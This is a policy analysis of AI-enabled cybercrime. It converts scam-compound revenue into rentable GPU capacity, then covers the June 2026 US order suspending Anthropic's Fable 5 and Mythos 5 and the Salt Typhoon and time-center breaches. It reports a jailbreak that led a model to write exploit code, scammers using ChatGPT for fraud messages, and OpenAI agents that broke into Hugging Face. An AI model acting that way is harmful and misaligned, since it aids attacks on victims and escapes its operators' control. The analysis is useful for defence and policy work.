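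The largest figures are for the compounds' worldwide revenue. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the regional industry's profits at just under $40 billion a year in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), which seeks forfeiture of Chen's bitcoin, cites estimates of $50 billion to $75 billion for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and $12.5 billion to $19 billion for Cambodia alone. Prosecutors took the regional figures from a research consultancy's report, so citing them in a court filing does not make them more reliable.

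Researchers usually calculate such totals by multiplying the estimated number of workers by the estimated revenue per worker. The complaint puts the workforce in the three countries at more than 350,000. If 350,000 workers earn the syndicates $50 billion to $75 billion a year, each brings in $143,000 to $214,000, or roughly $400 to $600 a day. Nobody has counted the workers, and accounts of daily revenue come from a small number of compounds. If either estimate is double the true figure, the total will be doubled too.

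The estimate of $50 billion to $75 billion is nine to thirteen times the $5.8 billion reported to the FBI, but the two figures are compatible. If Americans lost $10 billion and accounted for a fifth of all losses, the world total would be $50 billion. Ransomware payments are at most a sixtieth of the global estimate because ransomware has thousands of victims a year instead of millions.

### From money to chips

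The number of H100s that a criminal group could rent for a year is

N = revenue / (price per H100-hour × 8,766 hours)

At $2.50 an hour, the price used above for stolen accounts, criminals with $1 billion could rent about 46,000 H100s for a year, equal to 0.2% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With $40 billion, they could rent about 1.8 million, or 9%.

Epoch AI reported a 30% rise in rental prices for early 2026, which would bring $2.50 an hour to $3.25. Large buyers may pay more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If all that money paid for the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, each would cost $5.70 an hour. The real price must be lower because the deal also covers part of Colossus 2. At $5.70 an hour, $1 billion would rent 20,000 H100s for a year.

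No criminal organization can spend all its revenue on compute, because it has to pay workers, launderers and corrupt officials, and its owners take a profit. At a rental price of $3.25 an hour, the table shows how much compute all of the revenue would rent, which is the theoretical maximum, and how much 2% would rent. Nobody has published figures on what criminals spend on AI, so the 2% is an assumption, and probably a generous one.

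| Source of money | Amount per year | H100s if criminals spend all of it | Share of 20 million | H100s if they spend 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware payments, 2025 | $0.82 billion | 29,000 | 0.14% | 580 |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI, 2024 | $5.8 billion | 204,000 | 1.0% | 4,100 |
| Cambodian scams, low estimate | $12.5 billion | 439,000 | 2.2% | 8,800 |
| Southeast Asian scams, UN estimate | $40 billion | 1.4 million | 7.0% | 28,000 |
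| Mekong scams, high estimate | $75 billion | 2.6 million | 13% | 53,000 |

These shares are already out of date, because Epoch AI expected the world's stock of compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026. At that rate, $40 billion would rent only about 2% to 4% of it by the end of the year.

If the United States used 1% of its end-2025 compute for defense, and ransomware gangs used all 580 of their H100s for attack, *R* would be about 250, close to the 240 calculated for Vapor Panda's campaign. Against 28,000 H100s paid for by scams, *R* would be about 5. But scam operators would use most of their chips to talk to victims rather than to break into networks. Banks, phone companies, messaging services and the victims themselves defend against that kind of attack, and a government's cyber defense center would rarely encounter it.

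### What one attempt costs

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt on a simulated company network at £65, or roughly $85. Eighteen months earlier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the best public models had made almost no progress on such an attack. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of it, getting through nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor.

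But £65 (about $85) paid only for an attempt. The models were especially bad at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They were also fairly easy to detect. Spending more would have bought more attempts that failed at the same points. By July, the downloadable model Kimi K3 could finish a different simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If each of those attempts had also cost $85, a success would have cost about $850 on average.

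Ransomware gangs can easily afford AI-run attacks. If Qilin had made 100 AI-run attempts for each of the 365 victims it claimed in three months of 2026, it would have spent about $3.1 million. All ransomware gangs combined collect about $205 million in an average three months, so even this wasteful campaign would have used 1.5% of the industry's revenue. Real networks are larger and better defended than simulated ones, but the cost could be ten times higher and still leave a large profit.

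Ransomware gangs' revenue does not seem to depend mainly on how many attacks they make. Chainalysis found that payments did not increase in 2025 even though gangs claimed many more victims. Many victims refuse to pay, often because they have working backups, and an attacker with unlimited compute would face the same refusals. It might find richer victims or steal more damaging data, but that would take judgment as well as compute.

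A lack of skilled people is a more plausible limit on a gang than a lack of money, though that limit is weakening. A gang still needs people who can choose targets, check an agent's claims and negotiate a ransom. Free tools such as ARTEX have removed part of the work, and gangs have more than enough money to hire specialists for the rest. Access to the best models is harder to buy because their makers can refuse customers or cut them off, which is one reason criminals use stolen accounts. For attacks on well-maintained networks, a gang would probably gain more from one reliable account with a leading closed model than from another thousand chips.

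### What stops criminals from buying compute

Criminals have to launder stolen money before they can safely spend much of it on chips. Prince Group's payroll ledgers for its gambling business allegedly carried the warning "Employee wages - Please use clean money to pay." A cloud company that receives cryptocurrency traceable to a fraud may report it or lose it to a court, so it needs to be paid in clean money too. Launderers take a share, and the process takes time. But a gang that needs a few hundred chips has to launder only a few million dollars, which these groups already do routinely.

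Identity checks would probably stop small criminals more often than large ones. A teenager with a stolen credit card may fail them, but a conglomerate with more than 100 companies can rent servers through one with a real office and a plausible business. Prosecutors say that one company connected to Chen opened an American bank account by claiming to invest personal wealth, and that it understated its expected transactions by more than 1,000%. American banks have long been legally required to check their customers, and cloud companies, which have less experience with this, would find it difficult to do better.

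The chip shortage is a stronger barrier to very large purchases. A gang trying to spend $1 billion would be looking for about 35,000 H100s, more than a tenth of Colossus 1, in a market where the leading AI companies are competing for whole data centers. A new customer of that size would attract questions. A gang that wanted 300 chips could split its order among several small providers and would mainly notice the higher price.

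Seizures can take a large part of a criminal fortune, but usually after a long delay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes an unusually fast case, in which prosecutors claimed $1.1 billion of the more than $6 billion that North Korean hackers had stolen from Binance the month before. In the Prince Group case, ten years passed between the alleged start of the fraud and the forfeiture claim. Criminals who save in cryptocurrency can also lose money when its price falls. At the late November 2026 bitcoin price of $61,753 shown by CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026), the bitcoin claimed in the Prince Group case was worth about $7.9 billion, half as much as when the United States announced its claim.

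Rivalry is the main reason not to treat the whole scam industry as one attacker. The indictment describes an enforcer who used corruption and violence to keep Prince Group dominant over other scam operators. The same man allegedly told a Chinese police official to have local officers rob businesses and then offer them the group's protection. In another case, an employee fled with the group's money. People who treat one another this way are unlikely to put $40 billion into a shared data center.

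Syndicates may not need to pool their revenue. If 100 of them divided the $40 billion equally, each would earn $400 million, and 2% of that would rent about 280 H100s for a year. By the estimate for North Korea, 165 H100s can run 300 agents even with inefficient software. Rivalry therefore prevents criminals from building up as much compute as a great power, but each large syndicate can still rent enough for a serious hacking campaign.

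Prince Group's worst setback did not depend on compute. The group operated freely in Cambodia for years and allegedly paid Chinese security officials for warnings of raids. According to *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026), pressure from the United States, China and Thailand eventually forced the Cambodian government to raid the compounds. The group has largely closed since Chen's arrest, although the US Treasury sanctioned another four people and 41 companies in November 2026 because executives were still moving money through shell companies.

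### How far the compounds use AI

The indictment covers about ten years of Prince Group's alleged business and describes phones, scripts and forced labor, but no AI. Evidence from other operations shows that compounds have since started using AI, mostly to help their workers. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for a romance and investment scam. Later that year, former workers from compounds in Myanmar told Reuters that they had used ChatGPT to write convincing replies to Americans. With such a tool, a worker who speaks little English can hold a long conversation with an American victim, and an operator can move the same worker to German or Japanese victims the next day.

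Scammers also use AI to change their faces and voices. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that took about $46 million and used deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings) in video calls. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime found that mentions of deepfakes in online marketplaces serving Asian scammers rose more than 600% in the first half of 2024. That figure measures advertising and talk, so actual use may have grown much less.

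AI may make scams more profitable, but the evidence is ambiguous. Chainalysis found that scam operations that paid sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much as those that didn't. Large, successful operations can also most easily afford new tools, so some of the difference would exist without AI.

The compute needed to automate all the conversations would be small. Suppose that AI replaces every one of the 350,000 workers in the Mekong compounds, and that each replacement sends one message a minute, day and night. Before each message it reads 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation, and it then writes 50. The replacements together read

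350,000 × 5,000 / 60 ≈ 29 million tokens per second

With the same model and chips as in the estimate for North Korea, an H100 reads about 5,000 tokens a second, so reading would take about 5,800 H100s and writing another 600. At $3.25 an hour, 6,400 H100s cost about $180 million a year, or $520 for each worker replaced. That is less than half a percent of the UN's revenue estimate. Live video would cost more, and some conversations would still need a person, but the cost of compute is clearly not why the compounds use so many workers.

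Forced labor may be part of the explanation. An operator that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by replacing them than an ordinary company would. The best models often refuse to help with fraud, and operators may not trust a weaker one with a victim who is about to send $100,000. But the workers are a liability, because they need guards and dormitories, and some escape and talk to the police. After the raids in 2026, according to Greig, prosecutors accused a Malaysian man of fleeing Cambodia, restarting his operation in Madagascar within months, and taking $516,695 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets there. He had to set up a new compound, which the authorities found and disrupted. An operator who had replaced most of the workers with rented chips would have had much less to move and hide.

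## Who belongs to the defending coalition: the US export order of June 2026

Most of the ratios so far treat the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI compute, as the whole defending coalition, but Barak's argument assumes a coalition of nearly everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, and Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. This showed other countries that they could not fully count on American compute.

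### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the model's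 maker. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that even parts of the NSA, the US electronic spying agency, lost Mythos 5 that month.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable had then identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order denied defenders a capability that attackers could easily get from other models.

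Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government's general worry was also reasonable, since Chinese state hackers had already used Claude for espionage. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* reports that officials acted at least partly because they suspected Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack US critical infrastructure.

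Access returned in stages. On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was back online worldwide the next day.

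By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, advance copies of its threat reports and a "significant compute allocation" for testing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

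### An export control on a running service

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave the country or to technical knowledge that passes to a foreigner. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the national security site Lawfare, note that the United States had previously applied them to chips but never to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the order's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

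Both grounds for the order were legally doubtful. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreigner in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

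The export order also went well beyond the approach the president had announced ten days earlier. According to Compliance Week, an executive order of June 2 asked for a voluntary framework under which developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The executive order did not authorize mandatory licenses.

### Objections from defenders and allies

Security professionals complained that the government had weakened the defense. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," said Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos organized an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. Defense One (2026) describes a letter on a "Free Fable" website that may be an early version of the same one. That letter had signatories from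 Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and several universities, and cited international competition and the need to repair vulnerable networks.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

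Allies were more concerned about dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls instead of receiving "something that gets imposed". So Sharaf, like Anthropic, objected less to controls than to how Washington had decided on them.

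### Who gets the best models early

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving defenders early use of its Mythos models. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organizations, which used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first.

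Anthropic has not published a full list. The names in the table come from Anthropic, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. The Tech Newsday article relies partly on the Financial Times.

| Country or body | Participants reported by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Okta |
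| South Korea | Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom |
| India | A small number of undisclosed organizations |
| Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Organizations not named |
| International bodies | NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

All of these countries are American allies or partners. Anthropic presented the choice in those terms when it launched the program. It warned that AI-assisted hacking could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies" and called the problem a priority for "democratic states".

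The June order divided the group again. It did not cover Mythos Preview, so foreign partners who already had that older model may have kept it. But the June 26 approval restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organizations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the others. On July 1, a European Commission spokesman said the EU hoped to "intensify" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, in the meantime. The press had named ENISA as a Glasswing participant a month earlier, but being on the list apparently did not settle whether the EU would get access to Mythos.

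Some of the government's new influence outlasted the order. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have also agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

These programs reach very few of the organizations that need them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members would be at most 0.1% of these, although many of them maintain software that millions of others use. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called for a much broader effort, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models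 improve* (2026). In their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they asked for a "global surge" while defenders still have time to repair old weaknesses. But a government order could still keep these companies' best models from most of the world.

### A majority in one jurisdiction

For 18 days the order took away the best models that ran on the coalition's chips, though it left the chips themselves in place. This raised the exchange ratio *k* for every defender who had relied on those models. The order also showed that the companies' consent is not enough to keep a foreign defender in the coalition, because the US government can give orders both to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the chips and run the cloud services, and to Anthropic and OpenAI, which own the models.

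The table shows how the coalition's membership affects two ratios, both of which assume that the coalition uses 1% of its compute for defense. The first ratio is for a lone hostile agent that uses 0.01% of the world's compute for attack, and the second is for China using 1% of its compute for attack.

| Coalition | Share of compute (*c*) | *R* against a lone agent | *R* against China |
|---|---|---|---|
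| Everyone | about 100% | 100 | – |
| Everyone except China | 90% | 90 | 9 |
| The United States alone | 72% | 72 | 7.2 |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 18% | 18 | 1.8 |

The last row is slightly too high, because its 18% includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even so, America's allies could easily outnumber a lone agent without American help. Against China they would have little margin, and if China raised its share for attack to 10%, their *R* would fall to 0.18. Europe and Japan therefore need America for a majority against a great power.

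Woodward and Rogoyski call this position a chokepoint, a term they take from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states turn control of a global network into power over everyone who depends on it. With AI, they argue, there is an added danger that a country loses the best models for defense while attackers keep nearly equal ones. A hospital or a ministry has to obey the law, while hackers can download open-weight models or hide behind ordinary accounts, as GTG-1002 did.

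One answer is that American AI companies need their foreign customers, who provide a growing part of their revenue. The companies therefore have strong reasons to keep the service running, and the government did reverse the order in less than three weeks. CEPA, a foreign policy institute in Washington, reports that European and Asian customers have begun to look for less erratic suppliers, and expects Chinese open-weight models to benefit. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes the same prediction. A government that wants the world to use American AI therefore undermines that goal each time it cuts off access.

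This commercial pressure probably makes long shutdowns unlikely, but it did not prevent a short one, and Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organizations took only 11 days. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the June order was a one-off, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

### What dependent states can do

Most states cannot solve the problem by training a leading model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that such a model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and the developer would have to spend more each year to keep up. They find no country outside the United States and China credibly on the way to independence. About 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has secured a huge data center campus by accepting US export conditions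 and limits on its cooperation with China.

They recommend a cheaper mixture, in which a government uses at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producing country, and keeps a downloaded open-weight model as a fallback. The government should store the weights and run them on chips in its own country, since a download site can close as suddenly as an online service. It should also test the switch regularly. They estimate that the hardware would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

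A middle power such as Britain can get a lot of defensive labor from AI despite the shortage of chips. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a leading developer's training cluster uses. At the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025, that is about 4,500 H100-equivalents. By the estimate used for North Korea, they could run about 8,000 agents at once, even with inefficient software. Moonshot recommends running its downloadable model Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, which would cost around $2.6 million at $40,000 each. Model quality is the bigger problem, because Kimi K3 is well behind the best American models at hacking tasks, which require the same skills as finding flaws before an attacker does.

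The fallback also has political risks. China could stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, for example after someone used one against Chinese targets. The United States might also restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models, according to reports in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies responded with a statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that both were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. If the United States imposed such limits and persuaded its allies to follow, it would control both the allies' first choice and their fallback.

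Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think the remaining problem is mostly diplomatic. They want allies to negotiate standing guarantees, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, and exemptions for national cyber agencies and hospitals. But allies may not fully believe these guarantees. The United States once kept the power to degrade or deny its GPS signal to civilians, and Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski also find that a state with little money would almost certainly gain more security from basic measures such as patching than from training a model.

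### How rivals cooperate against criminals

A US-led bloc would matter less if rival states reliably cooperated against common threats. Cybercrime is the best test of whether they do, because every government has citizens who lose money to it.

The Counter Ransomware Initiative has a broader membership than an alliance. The White House started it in 2021 with about 30 countries, and by late 2024 it had 68 members, including India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Members share information about gangs, and about 40 of the governments pledged in 2023 not to pay ransoms themselves. But Russia, whose police could do the most about ransomware, is not a member, and neither is China.

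Russia did help once, in January 2022, when the FSB arrested members of REvil at the request of the United States. The cooperation stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. The men's suspended sentences suggest that the cooperation was always limited.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime includes the rivals but requires less of its members. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, after Russia had proposed such a treaty. Dozens of parties signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union, but the United States did not. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Members must make hacking a crime, keep a contact point open around the clock and help one another collect electronic evidence. But a government may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and China does not extradite its own citizens. The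 treaty could help police catch a scammer whom no state wants to protect, but China could easily refuse to provide evidence about a contractor like QTFY.

China's campaign against scam compounds has been far more forceful than either agreement. Since 2023, authorities and armed groups in Myanmar have handed over more than 50,000 suspects to China, and in January 2026 China executed 11 members of a family that had run compounds near the border. No Western government has punished individual scam bosses as severely. Chinese pressure also helped prompt Cambodia's raids.

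The campaign served Chinese interests first. Many of the victims and forced workers were Chinese. A US congressional commission argued in 2025 that Beijing mostly pursued compounds that cheated Chinese citizens, and that this encouraged the syndicates to target Americans instead. In the Prince Group case, Washington and Beijing seem to have worked in parallel rather than as partners. Both acted against Chen Zhi without trusting each other, and the group largely closed, which is encouraging for a coalition against common criminals.

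Cooperation on AI itself has hardly begun. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some participants complained that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks did not seriously address the risks of frontier AI. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump returned to office, the governments talked mainly about chips and export controls. In July 2026, as a new dialogue on AI governance approached, Tech Policy Press urged both sides to use it as a way out of their contest. A planned meeting is weak evidence that either government would share logs or shut down computers in an emergency.

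### The majority as seen from Beijing

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. American companies give these models to selected defenders. Chen warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into attacks and threaten China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not accuse anyone of having used the models against China.

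Chen leads the ministry that QTFY and i-Soon allegedly worked for, and the article does not mention China's own hacking. Martin also describes leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure. Chen had other motives, since the article criticizes US export controls and presents China as an open alternative for poorer countries.

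The warning is still reasonable from Chen's position. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* refers to a report that the NSA has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later attacks. At equal fractions of compute, China's *R* against an American attack is about 0.14, and would be only 0.39 even if the rest of the world joined China. A Chinese official who accepted the compute-majority argument would conclude that the attacker holds the majority and that China needs more chips, its own models, or both.

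A program like Glasswing repairs software that China also uses, so Chinese networks should gain some protection even if China doesn't join. China Books Review's *Before parity* adds that China's push to replace foreign software could become a weakness, since American companies are unlikely to repair programs that only China uses. But in searching for flaws, American organizations learn of them before anyone in China can fix them, and Beijing has to trust that none of this knowledge reaches the NSA's attackers.

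### A rogue AI and a state's own hackers

China has good reasons to help against an AI that has escaped its developers. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published new AI guidance that lists "loss of control" as a core risk. An escaped agent would threaten Chinese companies as much as American ones, and the Chinese government would not protect it. China Books Review discusses a bargain to keep the most dangerous AI away from non-state attackers, in which the United States might offer China closely controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint.

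The Chinese government has no comparable reason to act against hackers who work for it. It denies that they exist, and they supply it with intelligence. Its record suggests that it would act against freelancers who harm China, such as the operator who broke into a Beijing district government, and leave alone those who attack foreign ministries. So the coalition's share *c* depends on the attacker. It could be close to 100% against a rogue AI, but it is at most 90% against Vapor Panda, because China, which probably sent it, holds the other 10%.

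Telling the two kinds of attacker apart takes time. In July, OpenAI's staff needed days to discover that their own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though both companies wanted to find out. If similar agents escaped from a Chinese developer and attacked an American company, the first evidence would be a Chinese model and Chinese servers, much as in an ARTEX campaign. Washington might assume that Beijing had ordered the attack. Beijing might suspect that a request for its logs was an attempt to spy, and it would have to ask its own agencies before it could rule out that the agents were theirs.

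China's compute would add little to the defense in such a case, raising *R* against the lone agent from 90 to 100. China matters mainly because an agent that copied itself onto machines there would be beyond the reach of any American order. Only the Chinese authorities could switch those machines off, so Washington would probably have to ask for help from the same security services it accuses of hacking it.

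## Open and centrally controlled networks as targets

The Chinese government can have an infected machine switched off because it controls the country's networks far more closely than the US government controls American ones. That power might also help it against another state's hackers. Salt Typhoon's entry into American telecommunications companies and a break-in at China's national time center, which the Chinese government blames on the NSA, give some evidence of how much it helps.

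### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials say works for the Chinese state. In December 2024 the White House confirmed that the group had breached nine telecom companies, but officials did not know how many Americans it had targeted (Fortune, 2024). China denies involvement. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims and says the hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

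Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said in February 2026 that the hackers had got in through basic weaknesses rather than previously unknown flaws, according to CyberScoop.

The federal government could not simply order a repair, because private companies own the networks. The Federal Communications Commission adopted security rules for them after the attack, but its Republican majority repealed the rules in November 2025, arguing that they were unlawful and that the companies were already cooperating. Even a federal order may not be enough. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States years after the government began forcing them out. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

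Removing the intruders has been slow. In December 2024, officials had no timeline for getting them out, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). A White House adviser said the hackers had erased logs and many companies had not kept adequate ones, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Fourteen months later, Machtinger called the threat "still very, very much ongoing", but he was speaking of the group's activity as a whole, so his comment does not prove that the group is still inside the same companies.

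The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* quotes a letter from the committee's senior Democrat citing reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers probably remain in American networks and that the companies have done little because of the cost. Outsiders cannot check these reports because AT&T and Verizon have refused to give Congress the security assessments they commissioned.

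T-Mobile did much better. After months of searching in 2024, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The company says the intruders came in through another provider's connection and never reached customers' calls or messages. But TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that T-Mobile's account lacks the detail needed to verify this.

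The American public has learned a lot about the attack, but some of it very late. In June 2022, a report for the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the phone networks, but CISA kept the report secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have let Congress impose standards in time to prevent the attack. That may be too hopeful, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the main weaknesses described in the report only for early reconnaissance, and regulators dropped their new rules even after the attack became public.

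### The National Time Service Center

On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which produces the country's standard time for phone networks, banks, power companies and the military. Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) notes that the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not give any in its post. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical report the same day.

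CNCERT's report describes an operation that lasted more than two years. From March 2022, the attackers spied on over ten employees through their foreign-made phones, and stole an administrator's password from one of them. Between April and August 2023, they used the password to log in to an office computer more than 80 times. They then installed spying programs, upgraded them in the spring of 2024 and moved on to other systems, including a login server. The last theft in the report was in mid-2024. The ministry says the attackers also tried to break into a precision timing system to sabotage it. Washington makes a similar accusation against the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which it says was preparing to sabotage American infrastructure.

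CNCERT blames the NSA mainly because one of the programs closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking framework. The resemblance is real evidence but not conclusive, because hackers leaked DanderSpritz in 2017 and others could have copied it. However, the version CNCERT describes has upgrades that would be hard to make without the original source code. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reports that no other government or private company has backed the accusation. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied it.

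The ministry says it guided the center's investigation and repairs, so it was clear who was in charge. But neither the ministry nor CNCERT has said when anyone noticed the intruders or how long it took to remove them.

| | Salt Typhoon | National Time Service Center |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | US and allied agencies, victims, private investigators | One Chinese ministry and CNCERT |
| Who could order a fix | Each company, for its own network | Ministry of State Security |
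| Time to remove the intruders | Months at T-Mobile; possibly unfinished elsewhere | Unpublished, after at least 14 months inside |
| What the public learned | Names of victims and official testimony, but not the security assessments | One official account, more than a year after the last recorded theft |

Cleaning up one institute is much easier than cleaning up a national phone industry, so even a quick repair in China would be weak evidence about how the two systems compare. The Chinese case does show that a powerful security ministry can miss an intruder in an important network for over a year.

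### What central control consists of

The Great Firewall, China's border filter, inspects traffic between China and the rest of the world and blocks forbidden sites and services. Its designers built it to control what citizens read and say. In principle it could also block servers that attackers are known to use, but the time center case suggests that it does much less against intruders. CNCERT counted more than a thousand operations in which the attackers used servers outside China. They made their 80 logins through an anonymity network, a kind of service that the filter tries to keep Chinese citizens from using.

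Some governments can also disconnect their countries from the global internet. Iran cut nearly all its citizens off from the foreign internet for about a week during protests in 2019, and again for several days in June 2025, during its war with Israel. Officials said the second shutdown was meant to prevent cyberattacks. By then, hackers had disrupted a state bank and taken about $90 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Russia passed a law in 2019 that lets its regulator filter internet traffic and take over its routing. Since 2025, Russian regions have often switched off mobile internet, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones.

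A shutdown can break an attacker's connection to machines inside the country, but it doesn't remove programs already there, some of which can keep working on their own. It also cuts defenders off from foreign software updates and AI services. T-Mobile got much of the benefit of a shutdown by cutting one cable, but finding the right one took months.

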